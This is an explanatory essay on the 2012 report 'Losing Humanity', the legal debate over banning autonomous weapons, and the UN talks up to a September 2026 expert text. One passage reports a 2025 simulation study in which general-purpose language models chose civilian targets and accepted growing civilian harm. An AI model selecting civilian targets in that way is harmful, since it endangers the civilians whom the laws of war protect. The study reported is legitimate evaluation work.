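# "Losing Humanity" (2012) and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

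## The report and what it meant by a fully autonomous weapon

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation based in New York, and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published the 50-page report *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* on 19 November 2012. The report is about "fully autonomous weapons", machines that would choose and attack targets without a person deciding. No army had such weapons at the time, but Human Rights Watch cited military and robotics experts who thought they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. It asked governments for a preemptive ban, meaning a prohibition adopted before the weapons existed.

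Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's Arms Division who also taught at the Harvard clinic, researched and wrote the report with help from two students. Steve Goose, the division's director, edited it. Noel Sharkey, professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, gave it a technical review. Sharkey was not a neutral reviewer, because he had been arguing against these weapons for five years and Docherty relied on his articles and on interviews with him for several technical judgments.

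Docherty asked all states to conclude a binding treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and to pass national bans without waiting for the treaty. She also asked them to review, from the start of development, any technology that could lead to such a weapon, and to publish their findings. Finally, she recommended that roboticists write a professional code of conduct like those that already existed in synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Goose explained the urgency in Human Rights Watch's press release, saying that the more countries invested in the technology, the harder it would be to persuade them to give it up.

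### Earlier warnings

Human Rights Watch billed the report as the first major publication on the subject by a non-governmental organisation, but researchers had raised the subject years earlier. Sharkey called for international legislation in a Guardian article of August 2007, which The Kurzweil Library summarised under the title *Robot wars are a reality*. Scientific American later reported that he wanted a global ban until autonomous weapons could comply with the rules of war. Docherty's recommendation did not include that condition. Also in 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* who should be held responsible for an atrocity committed by an autonomous weapon. In September 2009, Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann and Peter Asaro. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) urged states to begin discussing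 arms control for military robots, including a possible prohibition on armed autonomous machines.

The issue reached the UN General Assembly in 2010, in a report by Philip Alston, then the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions. Alston complained that human rights organisations treated robotics as an exotic subject that could wait until the machines were in use. He listed possible benefits of armed robots alongside the dangers and proposed that the Secretary-General convene a group of experts to consider whether lethal force should ever be fully automated, but he did not ask for a ban. According to a post on the blog Duck of Minerva on the day *Losing Humanity* came out, Article 36 was the first non-governmental organisation to suggest an outright ban, in April 2012. The same post called Human Rights Watch the most influential organisation yet to join the call. *Losing Humanity*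 thus gave an existing demand the support of a large, established human rights organisation.

### The laws of war

Docherty judged the weapons mainly by international humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, which limits how armed forces may fight. Much of this law is in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the protocol, but its core rules also bind states as customary law.

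Distinction, the most basic of these rules, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at military targets. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection while they do so, but states have never agreed on exactly what counts as taking part. A soldier fighting insurgents who don't wear uniforms therefore often has to judge people by what they are doing.

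Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Docherty sometimes paraphrased this as a ban on attacks whose civilian harm "outweighs" the military gain, but "excessive" gives a commander rather more leeway. The test is based on what the attacker could foresee. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected.

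Military necessity permits only the force needed to defeat the enemy, and it never excuses breaking another rule. It does not permit shooting soldiers who have surrendered, for example. The Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, applies to cases that no treaty covers. It keeps people under the protection of custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Docherty thought a weapon could be condemned under the clause even if it broke no other rule.

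Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaigning group took its name, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review. Docherty gave an example of how this process can fail. American military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review the Predator drone after it was armed with Hellfire missiles, because the unarmed drone and the missile had each passed a review separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again after any modification that alters its function. This advice is important for robots because their components can behave differently in each new combination.

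A review applies existing law, and no existing treaty prohibited fully autonomous weapons as a class. A new prohibition needed a forum, and Docherty's recommendation did not name one. States chose one a year later, when 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *Shaking the Foundations*. The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or prohibits particular weapons because they cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It had 128 parties in 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

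### In, on and out of the loop

Docherty classified robotic weapons by their level of human involvement, using terms from earlier US Air Force planning documents. With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only on a person's command, as the Predator drones of 2012 did. With a human on the loop, the machine selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects targets and fires without any human input. The scheme was still being cited in 2017, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* included a box on it under Human Rights Watch's name.

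"Losing Humanity" defined fully autonomous weapons to include both those with a human out of the loop and those with a human on the loop that are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited". Supervision can fail because the operator has too little time. The Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), an American gun that shoots down incoming shells, leaves its operator about half a second to veto a shot, according to the military analyst P. W. Singer, whom the report quoted. Operators in that position also tend to trust the machine even against the evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

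Supervision can also fail when one operator controls too many weapons. In August 2012 Boeing showed that one operator with a laptop and a military radio could command a swarm of unmanned aircraft. It is less clear whether that operator could supervise dozens of armed aircraft. Alston had cited research in which operators' performance dropped by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled just two unmanned aircraft at a time.

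The US Department of Defense issued its own definition in the same month as *Losing Humanity*. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (quoted in Human Rights Watch 2023). The Pentagon kept this definition almost unchanged in 2023, and later UN talks used the term in much the same broad sense. The American definition does not depend on how good the human supervision is. A gun that fires by itself under an alert operator with plenty of time to stop it is an autonomous weapon for the Pentagon, but it would not be a fully autonomous one for Docherty. Her definition takes in the quality of supervision, which is what she cared about, but it is harder to apply because an inspector would have to know how many machines the operator was watching, and for how many seconds, as well as what the machine could do.

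### Three weapons of 2012

Docherty insisted that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but described several "precursors". They make a good test of the definition.

The Phalanx, which the US Navy first mounted on a ship in 1980, is a gun that detects approaching missiles or threatening aircraft and shoots at them, at 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. Raytheon, the manufacturer, counted 890 in 25 navies by 2012. The Navy advertised it as the only deployed weapon of its type that could "autonomously" handle the whole sequence, from searching for a target to checking whether it had been destroyed. The political scientist Tom Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament that a Phalanx in automatic mode can engage missiles without immediate human supervision. This looks very much like a weapon with the human out of the loop, or so nearly out that it would count as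 fully autonomous under Docherty's supervision test.

Docherty excluded the defensive systems by calling them "automatic", using Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous robots. An automatic robot runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting a car. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it moves in open, unstructured surroundings and adjusts to what its sensors pick up. Docherty added that the defensive systems seemed less dangerous to civilians because they were stationary and built to destroy munitions rather than launch attacks. She still wanted them studied further, noting that intercepted rockets can scatter shrapnel over populated areas.

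A Phalanx is not much like a paint robot, because nobody controls what flies toward a warship and the gun has to distinguish a missile from everything else in the sky. By Docherty's own description, it can fire on aircraft as well as munitions, and newer models are meant to stop helicopters and small gunboats, which generally have people in them. The loop categories describe what the human does, while Sharkey's distinction concerns the machine's surroundings, so a weapon can be both automatic and out of the loop. Docherty's formal definition mentions only the loop, so the exemption for defensive systems rests on a criterion that the definition does not contain.

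Later research has made the exemption look weaker still. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied accidents in which four such systems brought down civilian or friendly military aircraft. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, and that in some situations the speed and complexity of the system made human control meaningless. Docherty had cited one of their cases in a footnote. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew decided to fire, so the case is poor evidence about machines that choose targets, but it is better evidence that a human in the loop can fail when operating a complicated system under stress, which is close to what Bode and Watts argue.

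Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against short-range rockets, nominally has a human in the loop. Its radar detects a rocket, the computer recommends a response in a split second, and an operator must immediately decide whether to give the command to fire. Docherty's definition extends only as far as weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited, so it would exclude Iron Dome however little time the operator had. Her recommendation to states is broader and covers any weapon with "such limited human involvement in targeting decisions" that people are effectively out of the loop. A system whose operator can only rubber-stamp the computer's advice might fall under that wording, but the label "automatic" would again exclude it.

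South Korea's SGR-1, which other writers call the SGR-A1, is a fixed gun post that the country began testing in the Demilitarized Zone in 2010. It costs $200,000, can detect a person two miles away by day, and carries a machine gun and a grenade launcher. Docherty reported that it could not fire without a human command, but also that the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum had described an automatic mode in which the robot makes the decision. Accounts still conflicted in 2015, when Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, collected press and expert reports that the gun can fire by itself, along with two denials from the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin. One piece of the evidence is thin, because Velez-Green inferred that the robot could take the final decision from a statement by the leader of Samsung's design team that a human "should" take it.

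If the automatic mode exists, the same gun has a human in the loop on one setting and perhaps none on the other. The definition then describes how a weapon is used as much as what kind of weapon it is, and nobody could tell by looking at the gun whether a ban covered it.

By Sharkey's test, the sentry has at least as good a claim to be automatic as the Phalanx. It is stationary and defensive, and the zone it watches is about as controlled as a military environment gets. Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human there as an enemy because no civilians live in the zone. Docherty nevertheless put it in the more worrying group of precursors, because all the weapons in that group could target human beings. That criterion is sensible, and arguably better than the distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons, but it is not the same distinction.

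Docherty wrote that "further study will be required" to decide where acceptable autonomy ends. That is defensible in a report meant to open a subject, since states usually settle definitions while negotiating a treaty. Still, the answer determined whether a ban would cover guns already aboard the ships of 25 navies or only machines that nobody had built. Popular Science's *Human Rights Watch Wants An International Ban On Autonomous Killer Robots* raised the difficulty on the day of publication, and Alston had warned in 2010 that some people used "autonomous" for a machine capable of moral reasoning and others for one that acts without human control. When the CCW held its first discussions in May 2014, the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, found them serious and thoughtful but noted a strong sense of confusion about what exactly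 the participants were discussing.

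## The argument for a ban, premise by premise

Docherty left open how much autonomy a weapon could acceptably have, but she was confident in her objections to weapons that exceeded that limit. She argued that they could not obey the rules that protect civilians, that they would feel no reluctance to kill, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did.

### Reading intentions

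To show why distinction is hard for a machine, Docherty imagined two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game and hold fire, but a fully autonomous weapon might detect only a person running toward it and two armed individuals, and might attack. The soldier's task is to judge what people intend, so better cameras would not help much. Drawing on work by Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, Docherty argued that people judge intentions partly by consulting their own emotions, which a robot does not have.

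Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied within months in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He accused Human Rights Watch of confusing whether the law forbids a weapon as such with whether it forbids a particular use. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it, while a biological weapon is unlawful even against enemy troops. Iraq's Scud missiles of 1991 were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities was a crime, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in the open desert. Because "not every battlespace contains civilians", as Schmitt wrote, a robot with no ability to tell soldiers from civilians would likewise be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert or warships far from any shipping lane.

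This is convincing as a point of law, but Schmitt accepted that a robot designed to attack people in cities would be unlawful in itself unless it could distinguish civilians from combatants. A robot designed for the desert would need some limit on its range, area or operating time to keep it there. He and Docherty could therefore agree that an army must not send a robot that cannot make that distinction anywhere near the mother and her children, but they disagreed about whether armies could be trusted to keep it away.

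Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) answered Schmitt with the history of cluster munitions. Their defenders had also pointed to the lone military target in an empty desert, yet even generally responsible armed forces used them widely in populated areas. The Phalanx is a milder example, a gun for the open sea that the US military later put on land as C-RAM. This is a better argument for a ban than the claim that autonomous weapons would already be illegal, though it rests on a prediction about how armies will behave.

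Schmitt also doubted that people are as good at distinction as Docherty assumed. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. The Vincennes's computers correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack. Both cases support trusting instruments over human perception when the target is an aircraft, but they are weaker evidence about people on foot, and in Docherty's example the whole difficulty is interpreting how such people behave.

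### Weighing civilian harm

Docherty's example for proportionality was an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Even if it has identified the leader correctly, it still has to estimate the civilian harm as cars come and go and perhaps a school bus drives in. It also has to decide how much the leader's death is worth, which depends on who the leader is and on the stage of the war. Docherty thought that no algorithm could make this value judgment. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I describes it as a matter of "common sense and good faith".

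Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already proposed a design intended to keep a robot's attacks within the laws of war. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he described an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It first checks the proposal against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the army's rules of engagement. It blocks any attack that breaches a prohibition or that the robot's orders don't require. It then estimates the military effect and civilian harm of the available options, and permits fire only if one of them satisfies every constraint and keeps the harm proportionate to the importance of the target.

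With the leader in the city, the governor would confirm that the target was lawful, calculate the expected deaths, and recalculate them when the bus appeared. Computers do repeated calculation well, but somebody has to supply a figure for the value of killing this leader. The governor's list of prohibitions also depends on how well the software decides who is a civilian.

Schmitt suggested something similar. Armed forces already use a standard procedure to predict the civilian casualties of a strike, and he thought a machine could carry it out about as reliably. He conceded that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future. A commander could instead set a very low limit in advance on the civilian harm acceptable for destroying a tank. The machine might raise the limit if it found many tanks together, or lower it if the tank was driving away from the front. The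 law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), proposed a cruder rule for early systems, which would hold fire or ask a human whenever a person was within a set distance of the target.

In all these designs, the commander still makes the judgment, but makes it earlier. That works tolerably for a tank in open country, where little is likely to change between setting the limit and firing. It works much less well for the leader in the city, because the judgment can be out of date within minutes.

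### Compassion and rage

Docherty next claimed that robots would lack compassion, which she regarded as a check on killing separate from the law. She worried especially about dictators, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a ruler with an army of robots would not have to fear mutiny. Human Rights Watch returned to the theme in 2014, citing research that found soldiers had "an intense resistance to killing their fellow man".

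Arkin replied that robots would also lack fear, anger and the desire for revenge. A robot does not need to protect itself either, so it can wait to shoot until it is certain. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect. Schmitt made the same point, citing Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur.

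Emotions both restrain soldiers and lead them to commit abuses, and neither side had measured which effect is larger. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that human rights law does not require compassion, and valued it because it makes people more likely to comply. By that reasoning, a machine that complied more often without compassion would be an improvement. Dictators are a harder case for Arkin, because his governor enforces only the constraints its owner installs, and a ruler who wants to shoot protesters will not install a constraint against it.

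### Who would answer for an unlawful killing

Like Sparrow in 2007, Docherty asked who could be held responsible if a robot killed civilians unlawfully, and considered each candidate. The machine is the easiest to rule out. It cannot suffer, so convicting it would neither deter other machines nor give its victims any sense of justice.

The commander seems a better candidate for liability, because the law already punishes superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch explained why this doctrine fits robots badly. A crime requires a guilty mind, so a robot cannot commit one, and the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Even if courts ignored that problem, they would have to decide what the commander should have known. If one robot had mistaken a civilian for a combatant, its commander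 might be on notice about that robot only, or about every robot running the same software. A robot may also act too fast for anyone to stop it.

Programmers often could not foresee what an autonomous weapon would do in a new situation. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. That leaves the manufacturer, which victims might sue for damages. But American law generally protects a contractor that followed the government's specifications and did not mislead the military, and it bars claims arising from combat. In any case, most victims would struggle to pay for a technically complicated lawsuit in a foreign country.

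Schmitt thought the inquiry started from a false premise, since a human programs the weapon and a human decides to use it. An operator who sends a robot that cannot recognise civilians into a place where civilians and fighters mix has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so has the commander who ordered it. Anderson and Waxman added that trials of individuals are only one way of enforcing the laws of war, and that the law has its greatest effect on how a whole side plans and fights. They did not want to give up a weapon that reduced harm just so there would always be a person to blame.

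Human Rights Watch agreed that people who used a robot intending to commit a crime could be convicted, and that it would be relatively easy to hold the state responsible. But it insisted that victims were also owed the punishment of individuals, and that compensation could not replace this. The remaining dispute is about a fairly narrow kind of case, in which a weapon passes its tests, an officer uses it in a situation that seems suitable, and it kills civilians in a way nobody intended or foresaw.

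On Schmitt's account, nobody could be convicted in that case. But often nobody can be convicted when a human pilot makes an honest mistake based on bad intelligence, so the gap is not unique to robots. Carelessness is a more serious problem, because a commander who has received no alarming information is not criminally liable for negligently failing to look for it. Robots could make such cases more common. States could respond by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly, which would be a much smaller step than a ban.

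### Public conscience

The Martens Clause allowed Docherty to appeal to public opinion, and she cited a survey by Arkin himself. He and Lilia Moshkina had run it online in 2007, and about 430 people completed it. More than half found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life in open warfare or covert operations. The respondents were volunteers, and Docherty did not claim their answers created binding law.

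Later polls with better samples found similar results. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported that 55 per cent of 1,000 Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons and 26 per cent favoured them. The campaign for a ban commissioned surveys from the polling company Ipsos, which found 61 per cent opposed across 26 countries in 2018 and 62 per cent across 28 countries in 2020.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that these majorities depended on how the question was asked. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he varied what he told Americans about the weapons. When he gave no context, 48 per cent opposed them and 38 per cent supported them. When he said that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives and would protect American troops, opposition fell to 27 per cent and support rose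 to 60 per cent. Support for developing the weapons also rose when he said that other countries or armed groups were developing them.

This gives opponents of a ban only limited support. Horowitz stipulated the benefits in his more favourable description, and the two sides disagree partly about whether autonomous weapons would have them. Still, a government in an actual war would describe the weapons to its citizens in much the same way, so the polls are weak evidence of a settled public conscience.

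Schmitt also raised a legal objection. He read the Martens Clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and thought it exceptionally unlikely that a new weapon would comply with all current treaties and customary rules and still violate the clause. Human Rights Watch nevertheless devoted a 46-page report to the clause, *Heed the Call* (2018). Its catalogue *Reviewing the Record* (2019) describes the report as demonstrating that the weapons violate both humanity and public conscience. The two sides disagree over what counts as a gap. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general rules on attacks apply to them as to any weapon.

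### Acting before the weapons exist

Docherty wanted a ban before states had invested in the weapons, but Anderson and Waxman thought she had misunderstood how autonomy would arrive. They described a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it only points out possible threats, and a soldier decides whether to fire. The next version begins the attack itself unless the soldier vetoes it. A later version needs a soldier's approval only when it predicts civilian harm above a certain level. The enemy learns to jam the radio link, so engineers make the robot less dependent on it. The robot gains autonomy through a series of changes, each with a sensible military reason, without anyone deciding to build a killer robot.

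Anderson and Waxman concluded that states would never agree on which version to prohibit. They also expected the states most likely to build such weapons to be least interested in a treaty, and thought compliance would be difficult because much of the underlying technology is civilian. They objected on moral grounds too, because autonomous weapons might eventually be better than soldiers at distinguishing civilians from combatants, and a ban that covered development would prevent anyone from finding out. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they called this "especially pernicious". Schmitt made a similar argument from law, which already requires attackers to choose the feasible weapon that does least harm to civilians without sacrificing military advantage. If that weapon were a banned robot, the commander could lawfully use a weapon that would harm more civilians.

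In 2013 the benefit of autonomous weapons was as speculative as the danger. Schmitt admitted that it was too early to conclude that they would do less harm, though nobody could rule it out. The argument from small steps is stronger, but it also supports Docherty. If autonomy grows without any obvious threshold, a government that waits for the finished weapon may never see a moment to object. Anderson and Waxman saw this and rejected waiting as shortsighted, because designs and legal opinions become hard to change early on. They disagreed with Docherty more about the remedy than the timing. They wanted the United States and its partners to lead the gradual development of shared standards.

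### What machines cannot do and what they should not do

Several of Docherty's claims are predictions about how well machines will perform. If a machine could read intentions and weigh civilian harm as well as a good officer, her arguments from distinction and proportionality would fail. A machine would pass what Anderson and Waxman called the "ethical Turing Test" if an observer who saw only its behaviour could not tell it from a human. The objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person would still apply to a machine that passed.

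Docherty knew that AI could progress faster than predicted. She treated the prospect of human-level AI as disputed, and cited Sharkey's view that it might be a century away or might never come. By 2026 that view looks far too cautious, since AI systems match specialists in many kinds of intellectual work. The toy-gun example is also badly dated. An ordinary commercial model can identify from such a scene that the guns may be toys and that the woman may be frightened for her children, and it does not need emotions of its own to do so.

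Suggesting the right interpretation is easier than acting on it reliably in combat, where the camera may be damaged and the enemy is trying to deceive the machine. In one of the few direct tests of models on targeting, Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose targets in 90 simulated crises. All three selected civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, and the models tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. These were general-purpose models that nobody had adapted for the task, and all three are old by the standards of late 2026. The test is evidence against using such models for targeting without adaptation, but it does not show that machines are incapable of distinction. The nearly fourfold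 difference between Llama and Gemini suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

Proportionality is harder to test, because experts have no agreed formula for the right answer. A model can now produce a reasoned assessment of a strike on the leader in the city. Judging that assessment requires comparing lives with military advantage, which Anderson and Waxman themselves called apples and oranges. A machine might therefore become good at judging proportionality without anyone being able to prove it.

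Progress in AI has probably strengthened Docherty's side of the argument about accountability. Anderson and Waxman expected programmers to write their value judgments into code, where others could examine them. Modern AI systems instead learn most of their behaviour from data, so an investigator can't look in the code to find how much weight the system gave a civilian life. This makes it harder to show that a programmer or commander should have foreseen a particular mistake.

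In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign had relied too heavily on the claim that the weapons could not distinguish civilians from combatants. Better technology could remove that objection, and it does not protect soldiers from a machine that can make the distinction. They proposed basing the case on human dignity instead. A machine that processes data to select a person to kill treats that person as an object, they argued, and this wrongs a combatant as much as a civilian, however accurate the machine is. Human Rights Watch had made a version of this argument in 2014, writing that a machine could not comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss.

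The obvious objection is that many deaths in war already lack dignity. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and it is unclear how it shows them more respect than a robot would. Anderson and Waxman held that what matters morally is how well the laws of war are followed, and that it is incidental whether the "package" following them is human or machine. The roboticist Amanda Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, also warned in 2019 against relying on dignity alone, partly because people mean different things by the word. A defender of Rosert and Sauer can reply that a person at least decided to fire the artillery and could have understood what that meant for the people being fired on. Whether this matters to the victim, or should matter to anyone else, is a question of values that testing a model cannot settle.

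The dignity argument also changes what a ban should cover. It gives little reason to ban a Phalanx that shoots at missiles, but it rules out a sentry gun that chooses human targets, and even an autonomous attack on Schmitt's tanks in the empty desert, because tanks have crews. Its supporters have to accept that autonomous weapons should be banned even if they turn out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a conclusion that Docherty's legal arguments let her avoid.

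## What the campaign and the UN talks achieved

The campaign got most governments to say they wanted new law. But by December 2026 states had not adopted the binding treaty Docherty had asked for, or even agreed that the document they were working on would be legally binding.

### The launch

Human Rights Watch, the first coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, announced the coalition in London in April 2013. The coalition called for a "preemptive and comprehensive ban" and included veterans of the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. In May, Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using the weapons until there was an international framework for them. This was a weaker demand than a ban because a government can lift a moratorium,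 but it came from an independent UN expert rather than an advocacy group.

The campaign's founding groups met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to form a coalition. *Losing Humanity* came out a month later, five months before the campaign's launch, so the report did not lead to the campaign. Human Rights Watch must already have been working on the report when the groups met. Both the report and the campaign followed from the organization's earlier decision to take up the issue.

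Human Rights Watch's decision to take up the issue probably mattered more than the report's arguments. In *Lost Causes* (2014), Charli Carpenter, who ran the 2013 poll, studied why activists take up some causes and ignore others. She found that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. Once one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups and governments begin to take it seriously, and without such backing a good cause can be neglected for years. Autonomous weapons were among her cases. Sharkey and Sparrow had made many of the arguments by 2009, but human rights groups paid little attention until Human Rights Watch took up the issue. The theory fits the timing, but drones were also in the news in those years, and one case can't show what would have happened without Human Rights Watch.

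### Talks from 2013 to 2022

Within a year of the report, the CCW's parties agreed to discuss the weapons, which is quick for the UN. They held informal meetings for three years. In 2016 they decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles were not binding and did not prohibit any weapons.

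The consensus rule stopped the talks from going further. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reported that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States blocked a move towards treaty negotiations at one session. Negotiations were blocked again at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several advocacy groups had pressed for them, but states agreed "merely to continue discussions", in the words of Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). Amnesty International UK counted 68 countries in favour of a legal instrument at that point, and campaigners began to consider a process outside the CCW.

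### From a ban to a two-tier treaty

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, changed its demand during these years. By 2025 it had more than 270 member organisations and wanted a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Diplomats call this the two-tier approach because the treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The campaign wants to ban systems that people can't properly control and systems that target people. It wants meaningful human control over all other weapons, which means that a person understands, decides on and can answer for each use of force. The ICRC recommended a similar division in 2021, with limits on the targets, duration and area of any autonomous weapon that remained legal.

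The difficulty of defining autonomy was probably one reason for the change. The UN talks had adopted a broad notion of autonomy that covers the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles and that few navies would give up. Two tiers make Docherty's exemption for "automatic" guns unnecessary, because a gun that shoots down missiles is regulated, while a sentry gun that chooses human targets is prohibited, however simple its program. The approach also appealed to governments that had refused a complete ban. In 2022 a group of European states including France and Germany proposed their own two tiers.

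However, the two-tier approach made the demand less clear. A government can endorse both tiers but agree to prohibit only weapons that no army would want, such as those that nobody could control. Docherty evidently thought the risk worth taking, since she welcomed a draft built on "prohibitions and regulations" in a statement she delivered in Geneva, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

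### The votes in New York

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to conclude a binding two-tier treaty by 2026. That autumn Austria took the issue to the General Assembly, which votes by majority. No single state can block a resolution there, but the Assembly can't bind its members. Its First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons four times.

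| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | States should hold consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | The CCW should finish its draft elements with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | The CCW should move on to negotiations |

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold 2026) reported that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution on 29 October 2026. Support was about as high in the first vote as in the last, so the campaign did not win over many new states in these years. The majority held even as the resolutions' requests became more ambitious. The most important change was the loss of support from the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions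 and against the next two.

States can vote for these resolutions without supporting a ban, or even a treaty. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. By that count, at least 33 of the 163 states that voted yes did not support one. Still, the number in favour has nearly doubled since 2021.

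Docherty's arguments had also spread to governments by the consultations of May 2025. Human Rights Watch recorded that Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among those worried that nobody could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's violations.

### The expert text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In March 2026 he said that states would realistically miss Guterres's deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By September, Automated Decision Research counted 70 of the CCW's 128 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of his draft. The group adopted its final text on 4 September.

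The text answers some of the questions that Docherty had left for further study. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch explained in a United Nations transcript that whether a system counts depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A sentry gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even if its owners normally keep it on manual. A weapon counts if the people planning the attack tell it to attack a type of target, such as tanks, and it finds the individual tanks by itself, but not if they have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation.

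The definition is still vague about what counts as part of a weapon system. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari compared it with earlier drafts, which required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Under that wording, a military weather station was not part of a missile battery, because the battery could fire without the station's data. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. Sari thinks that sensors and computers might now count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could feed information to one, and that states might then have to include them in their legal reviews.

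The rest of the text requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed earlier requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that users take ethics into account, and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch added that the final text also omitted earlier references to the design and development of the weapons, and to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a system chose a target.

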